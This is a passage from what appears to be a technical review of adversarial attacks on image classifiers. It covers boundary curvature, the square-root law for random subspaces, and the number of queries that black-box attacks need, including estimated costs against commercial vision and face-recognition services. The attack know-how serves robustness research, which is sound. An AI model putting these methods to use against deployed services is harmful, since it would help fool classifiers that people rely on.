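| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |
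| flat, d = 150,528 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |

On every network, and for subspaces with as few as 1% of the dimensions, the average semi-random norm is within 10% of the law's prediction, √(d/m) times r\*. The agreement is much closer than Theorem 2 guarantees.

Fawzi and colleagues also built a subspace from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", the conference's name, place and year. It had about 660 dimensions for an ImageNet image. The best perturbation in this subspace was a faint jumble of the words. It was invisible once added to the photograph, and the network labelled the result "pineapple". Only the positions and sizes of the words are random, so the theorem does not apply to this subspace, as they acknowledge. The example shows that a structured subspace can contain an invisible perturbation that changes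 the network's label. It does not test the predicted factor of about 15, because they give no norm for the perturbation.

### Departures from the flat prediction

On MNIST, most of the scatter in β comes from the random choice of subspace. At m/d = 1/100 the subspace has only 8 dimensions, and a flat boundary would give β = 1.11 ± 0.32, close to the reported 1.05 ± 0.34. The reported mean is slightly lower, as expected with ten classes, because additional classes can only shorten the perturbation.

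For the same reason, the mean of β for flat boundaries cannot exceed the values in the flat rows of the table, however many classes there are, but the reported means for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet do. At m/d = 1/100, the ImageNet networks average 1.04, compared with 1.00 for a flat boundary. With 1,000 images, the sampling error on that mean is about 0.002. The reported spreads of 0.06 and 0.08 are also too large, since a flat boundary gives 0.02. Either the boundaries bend away from the images, or the search often failed to find the shortest perturbation in the subspace.

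Curvature accounts well for the LeNet results on CIFAR-10. The sphere calculation predicts that a gentle outward curve lengthens the perturbation by a fraction of about κr\* × d/(2m). If the rival class filled a ball of radius 800 r\*, β would be 1.00, 1.01, 1.03, 1.06 and 1.10 across the five columns. The reported values are 1.01, 1.02, 1.04, 1.06 and 1.10.

The same explanation fits the ImageNet networks poorly. A ball of radius 1,350 r\* would produce the 4% excess at m/d = 1/100, but only 0.6% at 1/16, where the reported excess is 2%. Most subspaces of fewer than about 220 dimensions would also miss such a ball, yet the paper's cauliflower photograph changed label with m = 10 and even with a single random direction.

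An imperfect search is a plausible alternative explanation. Every perturbation the search returns changes the label, so an error can only make the perturbation too long. If the search does slightly worse inside a subspace than in the whole space, β rises above 1, and if its errors vary from image to image, the spread widens too. Fawzi and colleagues published only the means and deviations, which are not enough to distinguish the two causes. A stronger attack on the same subspaces would distinguish them, because it would find shorter perturbations only if the first search had missed them.

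### From β back to curvature

Fawzi and colleagues also argue that the boundaries of these networks must have limited curvature, because β is close to 1. This does not follow from the theorem, which shows only that small curvature implies the law. The law may well hold when κ is large too. One reviewer of their 2016 paper asked how anyone could know the curvature of the boundary for a general classifier, and another objected that the paper simply assumed the curvature to be well defined and small.

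The paper's direct evidence consists of plots of the decision boundaries of three classifiers, each for one randomly chosen image, in the plane spanned by the worst-case perturbation and the perturbation along a random direction. The boundaries look almost straight, except at the corners where two rival classes meet. Fawzi and colleagues estimated the curvature of the plotted lines for one classifier and found that it would satisfy the corollary's condition even for m = d/1,000. But each plane shows how the boundary bends along only one random direction, while κ depends on the most curved direction. They acknowledge this and explain that κ is difficult to estimate in high dimensions.

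Some of the same researchers measured curvature properly soon afterwards. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found the closest boundary point to each, for LeNet and for a second small network called NiN. The curvature of the boundary along a direction v that runs along its surface is

vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F‖),

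where F is the predicted class's score minus the rival's, ∇F is its gradient and H is its matrix of second derivatives. The principal curvatures are the values this formula takes along a special set of perpendicular directions, beginning with the one in which the boundary curves most. For an image with 3,072 numbers there are 3,071 of them.

The boundary was nearly flat along most directions but curved substantially along a few, more often away from the image than towards it. These few directions were largely the same for different images. The boundary near new images curved far more along shared directions estimated from 100 training images than along random directions.

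Random noise confined to the 200 most curved shared directions changed LeNet's labels much more often than noise of equal length outside them. The worst-case perturbations also lay largely among these directions, with an average alignment of 0.64 for LeNet and 0.60 for NiN. Random noise had an alignment of 0.25, close to the projection lemma's prediction of √(200/3,072) ≈ 0.255.

Jetley, Lord and Torr, who were not part of the original group, confirmed the importance of the curved directions in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018). They extracted the directions for several networks, using methods very similar to the original group's, and then moved images along them. A large enough step either way along the direction in which a class's boundary curved most strongly towards the images pushed most images into that class. They argue that networks rely on these same directions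 to classify ordinary images, so suppressing them reduces accuracy.

The measurements explain why the law can hold although the theorem's condition probably does not. Since κ is at least as large as the largest principal curvature, a few strongly curved directions are enough to make it large. These directions have little effect on an attacker confined to a random subspace, because the sideways part of the perturbation points in a nearly random direction along the boundary, where the curvature is, on average, the mean of all the principal curvatures. If 1% of the directions had curvature c and the rest were flat, this attacker would typically encounter a curvature of c/100. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), an early version of the paper that reused the projection lemma, shows a consistent pattern in slices through the boundaries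 of LeNet and of CaffeNet, an ImageNet network. Slices along random directions were nearly flat, while slices along perturbations that fool most images at once curved strongly towards the image.

The sign of the mean curvature is also consistent with the β table. If the boundary bends away from the image on average, the semi-random perturbation is slightly longer than the flat law predicts, as it is for LeNet on CIFAR-10. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of the 2018 study, reports that the mean curvature of the boundary close to each image has the expected sign for 97% of images with LeNet and 94% with NiN, although the signs in its table are the reverse of those in its text.

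They also checked the sign at a larger scale by building a detector that relies on it. Near an image that an attacker has just pushed across the boundary, the curvature should have the opposite sign. The detector estimates the mean curvature from a sample of random directions and flags an image if the sign is reversed. With the best threshold it was more than 95% accurate on GoogLeNet, and it recovered the original label for 92% of the perturbed images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19. It could hardly work unless most boundaries near ImageNet photographs had the same bias in curvature. It was less accurate when the researchers multiplied the perturbations by two or five, since curvature describes the boundary only close to the point of measurement.

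### Recent architectures

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, challenged the formulas behind these measurements. To isolate the bending along the boundary, the earlier papers remove the component of H along the gradient, but their printed formula does this correctly only if the gradient has length 1. Paiton and colleagues tested a formula of this kind on spheres, whose curvature is known, and its errors were often enormous.

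They also report errors for a version by Poole and colleagues (2016), which scales the gradient to length 1. For a sphere of radius R in n dimensions, those errors equal exactly 1/(nR), as they would if the calculation got n − 1 curvatures right and added a spurious zero for the direction perpendicular to the boundary. One extra zero makes a negligible difference in 3,072 dimensions. The 2017 and 2018 findings therefore stand if the researchers' code scaled the gradient, although their printed formula does not. Neither paper makes clear whether the code did.

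Paiton and colleagues derived their own curvature formula, trained networks with smooth units in place of ReLU so that second derivatives exist, and measured the principal curvatures of a ResNet-50's boundary near 50 CIFAR-10 images. Near every image, the boundary curved toward the image in some directions and away from it in others. For the ordinarily trained network, the mean curvature tended to be negative, meaning that the boundary bent away from the image on average, as in the earlier studies. Curvature was notably smaller in subspaces spanned by random directions than in subspaces spanned by ten perpendicular directions in which an attack had found the boundary to be close. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images as well as clean ones, flattened the boundary, though much less visibly in random subspaces, where there was less curvature to remove. A smaller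 check on a WideResNet-70, with ten images, gave largely similar results.

None of this work repeats the 2016 experiment. Paiton and colleagues measured curvature and distances in subspaces chosen by an attack, and did not compare the shortest perturbation in a random subspace with r\*. Nobody seems to have published β for a residual network, a vision transformer, or any adversarially trained network.

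The 2016 test also leaves out the smallest subspaces on large images. The lowest m on ImageNet was about 1,505. For an attacker limited to 150 random directions, d/m would be ten times larger, and any effect of curvature would grow roughly in proportion. If curvature caused all of a 4% excess at m = 1,505, the excess could reach 40% or more at m = 150. The cauliflower photograph is the paper's only evidence from that range.

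## Counting the random directions a black-box attack needs, 2018–2020

An attacker usually starts with a budget ε and wants to know how many random directions will bring a label change within it. By the square-root law, the semi-random norm of √(d/m) × r\* fits the budget once

m ≥ d (r\*/ε)².

| Budget, as a multiple of r\* | Directions, d(r\*/ε)² | Share of d | Enough for 95% of random subspaces |
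|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6,021 | 4% | about 6,200 |
| 10 | 1,505 | 1% | about 1,600 |
| 20 | 376 | 0.25% | about 420 |
| 50 | 60 | 0.04% | about 80 |

The values are for d = 150,528. At m = d(r\*/ε)², about half of all random subspaces contain a short enough perturbation. The last column comes from the exact distribution of the projection for a single flat boundary. An attacker whose first directions are poor can make up for them by drawing a few more.

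The number of directions needed is proportional to (r\*/ε)², so doubling the budget ε cuts it to a quarter, and a defence that doubles r\* quadruples it. It is also proportional to the input dimension, so at fixed r\* and ε an image with twice as many numbers takes twice as many directions. Each new direction shortens the perturbation by less than the one before, with the m-th shortening it by a fraction of about 1/(2m), which is 5% for the tenth and 0.05% for the thousandth.

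The law gives the length of the best perturbation in the subspace, which a black-box attacker still has to find by probing.

### What the probes reveal

Suppose the attacker probes along n directions u₁, ..., uₙ of length 1, all perpendicular to each other, and measures the slope of the margin along each. If v is the true gradient of the margin, the slope along uᵢ is v·uᵢ. Multiplying each direction by its slope and adding the results gives

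(v·u₁)u₁ + ... + (v·uₙ)uₙ,

which is the projection of v onto the span of the probes. The attacker now knows the part of the gradient inside the subspace exactly and nothing about the rest. The cosine similarity between this estimate and the true gradient is the length of the projection divided by the length of v. That is the alignment ρ, so for random directions it is about √(n/d).

Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021) showed in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* that the average squared cosine is exactly n/d, and proved that the projection is the best estimate possible from those n slopes.

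When the boundary is flat, the shortest perturbation in a subspace that changes the label runs along this same projection. A step against the estimate is therefore the semi-random perturbation, and it changes the label at length r\*/ρ. If the slopes are exact, a black-box attacker does as well as one who knows the whole classifier but can only move within the same subspace.

An attack can succeed with a poor estimate of the gradient, because the law requires only that the estimate's cosine with the true gradient be at least r\*/ε. With a budget ε of ten times r\*, a cosine of 0.1 is enough, which puts the step about 84 degrees away from the true gradient. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) bases its attack on the same intuition, that an attacker close to a boundary need not be careful about the exact direction.

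Most attackers draw their directions independently, without making them perpendicular. A theorem by Cheng, Dong and colleagues in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) implies that, for uniformly random directions, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about √(n/(d + n − 1)). At n = 1,505 this is 0.0995, compared with 0.1000 for perpendicular directions. The difference matters only when n approaches d, where independent directions reach a cosine of 0.71 and perpendicular ones recover the gradient completely. *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization* (2018) proves that, for a closely related estimator, perpendicular directions always give a smaller mean squared error.

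*Prior Convictions* reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Its theorem bounds the gap between the usual random estimator and the least-squares solution, which is the projection. But the bound printed in the main text is of order √(n/d), while the inner product it concerns is only about n/d of the gradient's squared length. For small n, the bound is therefore larger than the inner product, so the 2019 formula supports the conclusion better.

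### Adding up over several steps

Attackers rarely make all their queries at one point. If they draw new directions at each step, the relevant number of directions for a flat boundary is the total over all steps.

An attacker can split 1,500 probes into 15 steps of 100 probes each. A single step has a cosine of √(100/150,528) ≈ 0.026, so continuing in that direction without further probing would require 39 times r\*. Each later step uses new directions and is almost perpendicular to the earlier ones. If all 15 steps have the same length, together they make 15 times the progress of one step towards the boundary, but the perturbation is only √15 ≈ 3.9 times as long. The ratio of progress to length therefore rises by a factor of 3.9, to 0.100, and the attacker needs ten times r\*, the same as with 1,500 probes at a single point. Repeating the same 100 directions in every step would not improve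 the ratio.

Each step lowers the margin by its length times the slope just measured at that point, so the decreases add up even if the gradient changes direction along the way.

A more economical attacker also keeps the estimate itself. Meier, Mujika and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Gradient Estimation in Evolutionary Strategies With Past Descent Directions*, proposed using earlier descent directions to improve the next estimate. In the version that Cheng, Wu and Zhu analysed, the previous estimate becomes one extra probe, at the cost of one query. If D is the squared cosine between that old estimate and the current gradient, the new average squared cosine is

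D + (1 − D) × n/(d − 1).

When the gradient does not change, D carries over in full and each step adds about n/d to it, so D is again about 0.1 after 15 steps of 100 new probes each.

This attacker depends on a steady gradient. *Prior Convictions* reports a cosine of about 0.9 between the gradients at successive steps of an attack, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. Under the pessimistic assumption that every turn is in a new direction, D shrinks to 0.81 of its value at each step, and the stored estimate levels off at about 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5 steps' worth of probes. If the gradient only wavers around a fixed direction, the estimate keeps improving for longer.

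Since only the total number of queries matters, an attacker should do about equally well with a few well-informed steps or many badly informed ones. Cheng and colleagues' bound on that total does not depend on the number of probes per step. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) observed in *SurFree* that when a label-only attack used fewer queries for each gradient estimate, it made smaller but more frequent improvements and converged at the same speed.

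### Combining 1,000 directions or keeping the best one

An attacker could also use random directions, such as noise images, more crudely by testing N of them separately and keeping the most damaging one.

Along a random direction, the slope is about ‖v‖h/√d, where h is a standard Gaussian number. The typical alignment of a single direction is 1/√d. Combining N directions multiplies this by √N, while keeping only the best one multiplies it by the largest |h| among the N draws, which grows like √(2 ln N). For N = 1,000, these factors are 31.6 and 3.7. The limiting formula √(2 ln N) slightly overestimates the second factor, which is actually about 3.4 for an attacker who can move either way along each line.

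Combining 1,000 directions reduces the perturbation from about 388 r\* to 12 r\*, while using only the best of them reduces it to about 114 r\*. With 10,000 directions, the combination improves by a further factor of 3.2 and the best single line by about 17%. A single line that matches the combination of 1,000 directions turns up roughly once in 10²¹⁹ draws.

Nearly all of the information is thus in the many weak slopes, none of which is worth much alone. Their signs matter most.

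### The price of using only signs

SimBA, a random search by Guo and colleagues, takes steps of fixed length s along perpendicular directions without estimating a gradient. If adding a step does not lower the probability of the correct class, the attacker tries subtracting it. After T accepted steps, the perturbation has length s√T.

If the directions are random, the average step makes progress of s‖v‖ × E|h|/√d, where E|h| = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 is the mean size of a standard Gaussian number. Adding up T of these and dividing by the length s√T gives a cosine of

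√(2/π) × √(T/d) ≈ 0.80 √(T/d).

A projection would have reached √(T/d). The attack falls short of this because it gives every direction the same weight, including those along which the margin barely changes. To match the projection, the attacker can make the norm of the perturbation √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 times as large, or keep the norm and use π/2 ≈ 1.57 times as many directions.

This penalty for equal steps assumes Gaussian slopes, which random directions have. SimBA instead uses single pixel values or smooth, low-frequency patterns as its directions. If a few pixels carry most of the gradient, the average slope is much smaller than the root-mean-square slope, and the penalty is larger.

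Label-only attackers pay exactly the same price, for the same reason. In the attack of Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, the attacker first finds a point on the decision boundary and then makes small random probes around it. Adding the probes that changed the label and subtracting the others gives the estimate

(1/n) × the sum, over i = 1 to n, of φᵢuᵢ,

where φᵢ is 1 if probe i changed the label and −1 if not. On a flat boundary φᵢ is the sign of the slope along uᵢ, so the cosine is again about 0.80 √(n/d).

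Chen and colleagues prove that the cosine between the true gradient and the *expected* estimate tends to 1 as the probes get shorter. This result is easy to misread, because the expected estimate is what an attacker would obtain from infinitely many probes. The theorem does not bound the accuracy of an estimate from a finite number of probes. With 100 arbitrarily short probes, the estimate's cosine with the true gradient is 0.02.

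An attacker who sees only labels can also recover the full projection by using more queries per direction. SurFree searches a plane that contains the current perturbation and one new random direction. It tries angles in that plane and then halves the interval to find the point where the boundary comes closest to the original image. On a flat boundary, the perturbation after k planes is the shortest adversarial one in the span of the starting direction and the k new ones, which is the semi-random perturbation. Maho and colleagues point out that with all d − 1 perpendicular directions the process would end at the worst-case perturbation. SurFree needs fewer directions by a factor of 1.57, but this does not make up for the several queries that each plane takes, at least when the boundary is exactly flat.

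### From directions to queries

When an attacker can see the model's scores, estimating slopes with one-sided differences takes one query per direction instead of two, plus one query at the starting point, shared by all directions. SimBA averages 1.4 to 1.5 queries per accepted step. A perfectly linear score would give 1.5, because the first sign tried would be right half the time.

A label-only attacker makes one query per probe and some more to return to the boundary after each step. In the HopSkipJump settings listed in *PopSkipJump* (2021), the boundary search repeatedly halves an interval until it is d^(−3/2) of the distance to the original image, which takes about 26 queries when d = 150,528. The number of probes in step t grows like √t.

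The next table converts the earlier table's figures into query counts for a flat boundary, assuming 100 probes per step for the score-based attacker, 1.5 queries per signed step, and 100√t probes in step t for the label-only attacker. It omits the few queries that HopSkipJump uses to choose step lengths.

| Budget, as a multiple of r\* | Scores, measured slopes | Scores, fixed signed steps | Labels only |
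|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6,080 | 14,200 | 10,200 |
| 10 | 1,520 | 3,550 | 2,680 |
| 20 | 380 | 890 | 720 |
| 50 | 61 | 140 | 150 |

For most budgets, an attack that sees only labels needs less than twice as many queries as one that measures slopes from the scores. It also needs fewer than SimBA, because SimBA often queries both signs of a direction.

HopSkipJump also uses its probes almost as efficiently as possible. On a flat boundary, the ideal weight for a new estimate depends on how many probes it contains relative to all earlier probes. With this schedule, the ideal weight is about 1.2/√t of the current perturbation's length, and the attack uses 1/√t. The starting image adds some useless length, but only about 4% after eleven steps.

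Google's vision service charged $1.50 per 1,000 images in 2019, according to Guo and colleagues. At that price, the 301,000 queries for one full gradient would cost about $450, and the 1,520 queries in the table would cost about $2.30.

### Probes inside a random subspace

If fewer dimensions mean an easier search, an attacker might hope to save queries by first choosing a small random subspace and then probing only within it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, a label-only attack built on HopSkipJump, proved a theorem that settles the matter. Let the subspace have m dimensions and alignment ρ with the gradient, and let the attacker make n perpendicular probes in it, with n no larger than m. As the probes get shorter, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient tends to

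c × ρ × √(n/m),

where c depends only on m and lies between 2/π and 1. For large m, c is close to √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, the price of signs.

The proof first treats the attack inside the subspace as an ordinary label-only problem with m dimensions instead of d. Each probe has a random component aᵢ along the gradient's projection onto the subspace. If the attacker gets the sign of every aᵢ right, the cosine between the gradient estimate and this projection is the sum of the |aᵢ| divided by √n, which averages c√(n/m). The projection has cosine ρ with the whole gradient, so the estimate's cosine with the whole gradient is the product of these two cosines.

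A smaller subspace improves √(n/m) but usually lowers ρ. If the subspace is uniformly random, ρ is about √(m/d), and

c × √(m/d) × √(n/m) = c × √(n/d).

Confining n probes to a random subspace of dimension m doesn't change their expected alignment with the gradient while n is below m. A hundred probes have a cosine of 0.02 in the full 150,528-dimensional space and in random subspaces of 10,000 or 1,000 dimensions. Once n reaches m, the attacker has no new directions to probe, and the cosine stays at √(m/d), where d is the dimension of the full space. Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) ran attacks under this kind of confinement on CIFAR-10 images in *Subspace Attack*.

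The theorem also has a version for probes of finite length δ. Curvature can flip the sign of a probe that runs nearly parallel to the boundary, so the printed bound contains the ratio Lδ/(2‖v‖), where L limits how fast the gradient changes and ‖v‖ is the length of the whole gradient. The proof, however, applies to the part of the gradient inside the subspace, which is only ρ times as long, so the ratio should be Lδ/(2ρ‖v‖). Under the printed formula, a smaller random subspace would allow longer probes, but the correction cancels this advantage as well.

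Restricting probes to an m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space helps only if the subspace's alignment with the gradient, ρ, exceeds √(m/d), the value expected by chance. Li and colleagues report that a subspace with d/16 = 9,408 dimensions can reach ρ = 0.5, twice the chance value of 0.25. They put the resulting cosine for 100 probes at about 0.06, but their formula gives 0.04. This is still double the cosine for the whole space, so the subspace would need only a quarter as many probes to reach the same cosine.

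### Why worst-case bounds are so much larger

Results from zeroth-order optimisation, which minimises a function using only its values, seem to contradict these small counts. According to Cheng, Wu and Zhu, such methods typically take a number of queries proportional to d to reach a given precision. For smooth convex functions, they bound the remaining distance from the minimum value after T steps of n random probes by a quantity proportional to (d/n)/(T + 1). To make this bound small, the attacker would need nT to be many times d.

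The count d(r\*/ε)² is also proportional to d, but it can be small because the other factor is the square of the cosine the attacker needs. A cosine of 0.9 takes 81% of d, or about 122,000 directions, and 0.5 takes about 37,600. An attacker with a budget of 20 times r\* needs only 0.05. The optimisation bounds also have to cover the approach to a minimum, where the gradient shrinks and progress slows, whereas the attacker can stop as soon as the margin reaches zero.

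*Prior Convictions* directly tests how accurately an attack must estimate the gradient. The researchers changed every pixel value in 1,000 ImageNet images by 0.05 in one step, using the correct sign of the gradient for a random 20% of the values and a random sign for the rest. More than 60% of the images were then misclassified. The random signs cancel on average, so this step makes about a fifth as much progress as one with every sign correct. If the network were linear near each image, a step of about 0.01 with every sign correct would also have caused these same images to be misclassified.

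### Noisy scores, small budgets and curved boundaries

The counts assume that the attacker measures slopes exactly. But a random probe changes the margin by only about 1/388 as much as a step of the same length along the gradient, so a little noise in the scores can hide the change. If the error in each measured slope has a standard deviation λ times the typical slope, the cosine falls by a factor of √(1 + λ²), and the attacker needs 1 + λ² times as many directions. The count doubles at λ = 1 and is 101 times as large at λ = 10.

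*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) uses this weakness as a defence. It randomises a model's output without affecting accuracy, and reports that two finite-difference attacks then failed, even after they were adapted to the randomisation. Longer probes would raise the signal above the noise, but the boundary or the score could then curve more between the two readings.

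Rounding has a similar effect. Online services accept pixel values in steps of 1/255, and a probe of length 1 changes a typical value by only 1/388. HopSkipJump's default probes are far shorter, at 1/d of the current distance from the original image, so rounding would erase nearly all of them. Li and colleagues ran into this problem when they attacked two commercial face-recognition services, so they rounded every probe before sending it and computed the estimate from the changes that remained.

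At budgets close to r\*, the formula still holds for a flat boundary but is of little use to the attacker. With ε = 2r\*, the attacker needs 37,632 directions, a quarter of all dimensions, and might as well estimate the whole gradient.

Large budgets have the opposite problem, because the attacker travels far enough for curvature to matter. If the rival class fills a ball of radius R, as in the earlier example, its surface curves away by ε²/(2R) and the count becomes

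m ≈ d (r\*/ε + ε/(2R))².

A ball of radius R = 1,350 r\* would explain the whole 4% excess that Fawzi and colleagues measured on ImageNet networks at m = d/100. With that radius, an attack with a budget of 10 r\* needs about 1,620 directions, compared with 1,505 for a flat boundary. The curvature raises the number from 376 to about 500 at 20 r\*, and from 60 to about 220 at 50 r\*. Increasing the budget beyond ε = √(2Rr\*), here 52 r\*, no longer helps, because smaller subspaces typically miss the ball.

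Guo and colleagues' measurements hint at such bending. Using a ResNet-50 and a single ImageNet photograph, they drew random directions from their two sets and tried both adding and subtracting each one. If the score were linear, one of the two signs would lower the probability of the correct class for practically every direction. This happened for 98% of the low-frequency patterns but only 73% of the single pixel values.

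## Attacks in random and in chosen subspaces, 2018–2026

The query counts for black-box attackers come from the geometry of flat boundaries and can be checked against published attacks in several ways. Yan and colleagues came closest to testing them directly in 2019, when they confined an attack to random subspaces of different sizes. Most later researchers have looked for subspaces that align with the gradient better than random ones do, because confining an attack to a random subspace saves no queries.

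### An attack confined to random subspaces

Yan and colleagues attacked a wide residual network, a common kind of image classifier, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs (d = 3,072). For each image they generated m perpendicular random directions and kept them fixed throughout the attack. They used the bandit attack from *Prior Convictions*, which updates an estimate of the gradient at every step. Each step uses two queries to probe one random combination of the m directions. They allowed at most 2,000 queries per image.

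Once m passed 500, the failure rate and the mean and median numbers of queries barely changed. At m = 2,000 the attack failed on about 10% of the images, much as it did with all 3,072 dimensions. Yan and colleagues took this as evidence that the attacker's problem has an intrinsic dimension lower than the number of pixel values.

The query limit offers a simpler explanation. At two queries per step, an attack limited to 2,000 queries can try at most 1,000 directions, and most images need far fewer. When the same researchers ran a bandit attack in the full space with a limit of 10,000 queries, the median successful attack on a wide residual network took 266 queries, or 133 directions. By QEBA's theorem, restricting an attack to a random subspace does not weaken it as long as the subspace has many more dimensions than the attack has probes.

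The next table gives the expected cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients if the boundary were flat and the attacker drew the directions independently.

| Queries | Directions | m = 100 | m = 500 | m = 1,000 | m = 2,000 | Full space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 266 | 133 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

For the median image, the cosine levels off at about m = 500, where the reported curves also level off. The minority of images that use all 2,000 queries should still gain from a larger subspace, but they gain less if the gradient changes direction during the attack, because earlier probes then become less useful.

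The experiment would produce the same plateau on a two-class linear classifier, whose output depends on the input along only one direction. The plateau's position reflects the perturbation budget and the query limit, so it is weak evidence about the classifier's intrinsic dimension. The attack also has a per-pixel limit and moves by the sign of each entry of its estimate, so the final perturbation generally leaves the subspace and the experiment is not a clean test of the square-root law.

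### SimBA and the worst-case norm it implies

Guo and colleagues ran SimBA, their random search attack, against a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Each accepted step changed one randomly chosen colour value of one pixel by 0.2. The attack changed the label for 98.6% of the images, with a mean perturbation norm of 3.98 and a mean of 1,665 queries. The median was 944 queries, lower than the mean because a minority of images took many more.

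The figure of 1,665 is the average number of queries, not the number of pixel values that the attack changed. The table of results lists it under "Average queries", and the norm confirms this. After T accepted steps the norm is 0.2√T, so a norm of 3.98 corresponds to about 400 changed values, whereas 1,665 changes would give a norm of about 8. The remaining queries went to second attempts with the opposite sign, directions that the attack tried and abandoned, and the few difficult images.

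The law turns these figures into an estimate of r\*. With the penalty for equal steps, T random steps have a cosine of about 0.80√(T/d) with the gradient. Multiplying this by the norm gives

r\* ≈ 0.80 × 0.2 × T/√d ≈ 0.00041 T.

The mean of T over the images is at least 396, because a mean of squares is never smaller than the square of the mean. It is at most 1,665, because every accepted step takes at least one query. The mean r\* should therefore lie between 0.16 and 0.69.

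In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) tested the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the true gradient to minimise a weighted sum of a classification loss and the size of the perturbation. On ImageNet photographs, its perturbations had a mean squared error of 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ per pixel value. This corresponds to a norm of 2.05, which is 3 to 13 times the r\* that SimBA's results imply.

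The white-box value is almost certainly too high to serve as r\*. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a score-based attack that fooled a ResNet-50 on 87.9% of 1,000 ImageNet images with perturbations of norm 1 or less, using up to 30,000 queries. No successful perturbation can be shorter than r\*, so r\* was at most 1 for those images. The white-box value is also computed from an average squared error, which gives extra weight to the images with the longest perturbations, and it comes from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which trades length against loss instead of finding the shortest perturbation.

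SimBA's results are therefore compatible with the law but do not confirm it. A test of the law would measure r\* on the same photographs with an attack designed to find the shortest perturbation. It would also have to account for the slopes along single pixels, which may be more uneven than the Gaussian slopes assumed in deriving the factor of 0.80.

### Low frequencies

An attacker who can guess where the gradient lies does better with a chosen subspace than with a random one. Guo, Frank and Weinberger guessed that it lies mostly in low frequencies. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, expresses an image as a sum of perpendicular cosine patterns, from broad, low-frequency gradations of brightness to fine stripes. The broad patterns contain most of what defines a photograph's content, so a network that recognises content should respond strongly to them.

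They repeated the Carlini–Wagner attack using only the lowest frequencies in each colour channel. The table converts their mean squared errors into norms and compares the increase in norm with the increase for a random subspace of the same size.

| Dimensions | Share of d | Images fooled | Norm | Relative to the full space | Random subspace, √(d/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | all | 100% | 2.05 | 1 | 1 |
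| 2,352 | 1/64 | 100% | 3.23 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 588 | 1/256 | 95.5% | 4.92 | 2.4 | 16 |
| 147 | 1/1,024 | 56.0% | 4.85 | 2.4 | 32 |

In 2,352 low-frequency dimensions the perturbation grows by a factor of 1.6 instead of 8. The average in the last row is probably too low, most likely because it leaves out the difficult images on which the attack failed. Every perturbation available in 147 dimensions is also available in 588, so the shortest one for a given image cannot be shorter in the smaller subspace.

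Guo, Frank and Weinberger also added random noise to 1,000 photographs without any search. Noise of a given norm fooled a ResNet-50 most often when they confined it to about the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, which is the 2,352-dimensional subspace in the table, and least often when they used all frequencies. Noise is a useful probe because its effect depends on how much of the gradient lies in the subspace relative to the subspace's dimension. On a flat boundary, noise from a subspace with alignment ρ pushes the input ρ√(d/m) times as far towards or away from the boundary as unrestricted noise of equal length.

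The same factor determines how many queries an attacker saves. A chosen subspace multiplies the cosine of a gradient estimate by ρ√(d/m), so it cuts the number of probes needed for a given cosine by a factor of ρ²d/m when there are far fewer probes than m. For a random subspace this factor is 1. For the 2,352 low frequencies, the norms in the table suggest an alignment ρ of 1/1.6 ≈ 0.63, so an attacker would need about 26 times fewer probes.

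The reported savings are much smaller. The low-frequency version of the boundary attack, a label-only random walk, took about a quarter as many queries as the original, with a median of around 1,000. A score-based attack that estimates gradients took half as many queries when restricted to low frequencies. The SimBA paper by Guo and colleagues gives a similar ratio for the boundary attack, with averages of 30,000 queries for the low-frequency version and 123,407 for the original at similar norms. An alignment of 0.63 in such a small subspace is therefore doubtful. The overestimated full-space norm would explain this high value, because if r\* is smaller than 2.05, the low-frequency perturbations are longer relative to r\* and the alignment is lower.

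The low-frequency version of SimBA reached a mean norm of 3.06, against 3.98 for the single-pixel version, which corresponds to about 230 accepted steps instead of 400. Each low-frequency step therefore made roughly 1.7 times as much progress as a pixel step. The median number of queries fell from 944 to 582, and the mean fell from 1,665 to 1,283 according to the results table, or to 1,232 according to the text.

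Restricting an attack to low frequencies can also exclude the perturbation it needs. When Guo and colleagues tried to make the network predict a particular wrong class, the low-frequency version still failed on about 2.5% of the images after 60,000 queries, whereas the pixel version eventually succeeded on all of them. On CIFAR-10, where images are only 32 pixels wide, the low-frequency version took slightly more queries than the pixel version (353 against 322). Yan and colleagues also found no benefit from searching at lower resolution on CIFAR-10.

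### Fewer dimensions or lower frequencies

Low-frequency attacks search fewer dimensions and also choose which ones to search, so their success could be due to either or both. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) separated these two factors by comparing four sets of frequencies with the same number of dimensions: the lowest, the highest, a middle band and a random selection. With 128 of the 299 frequencies in each direction, for example, each set contained 18.3% of the dimensions.

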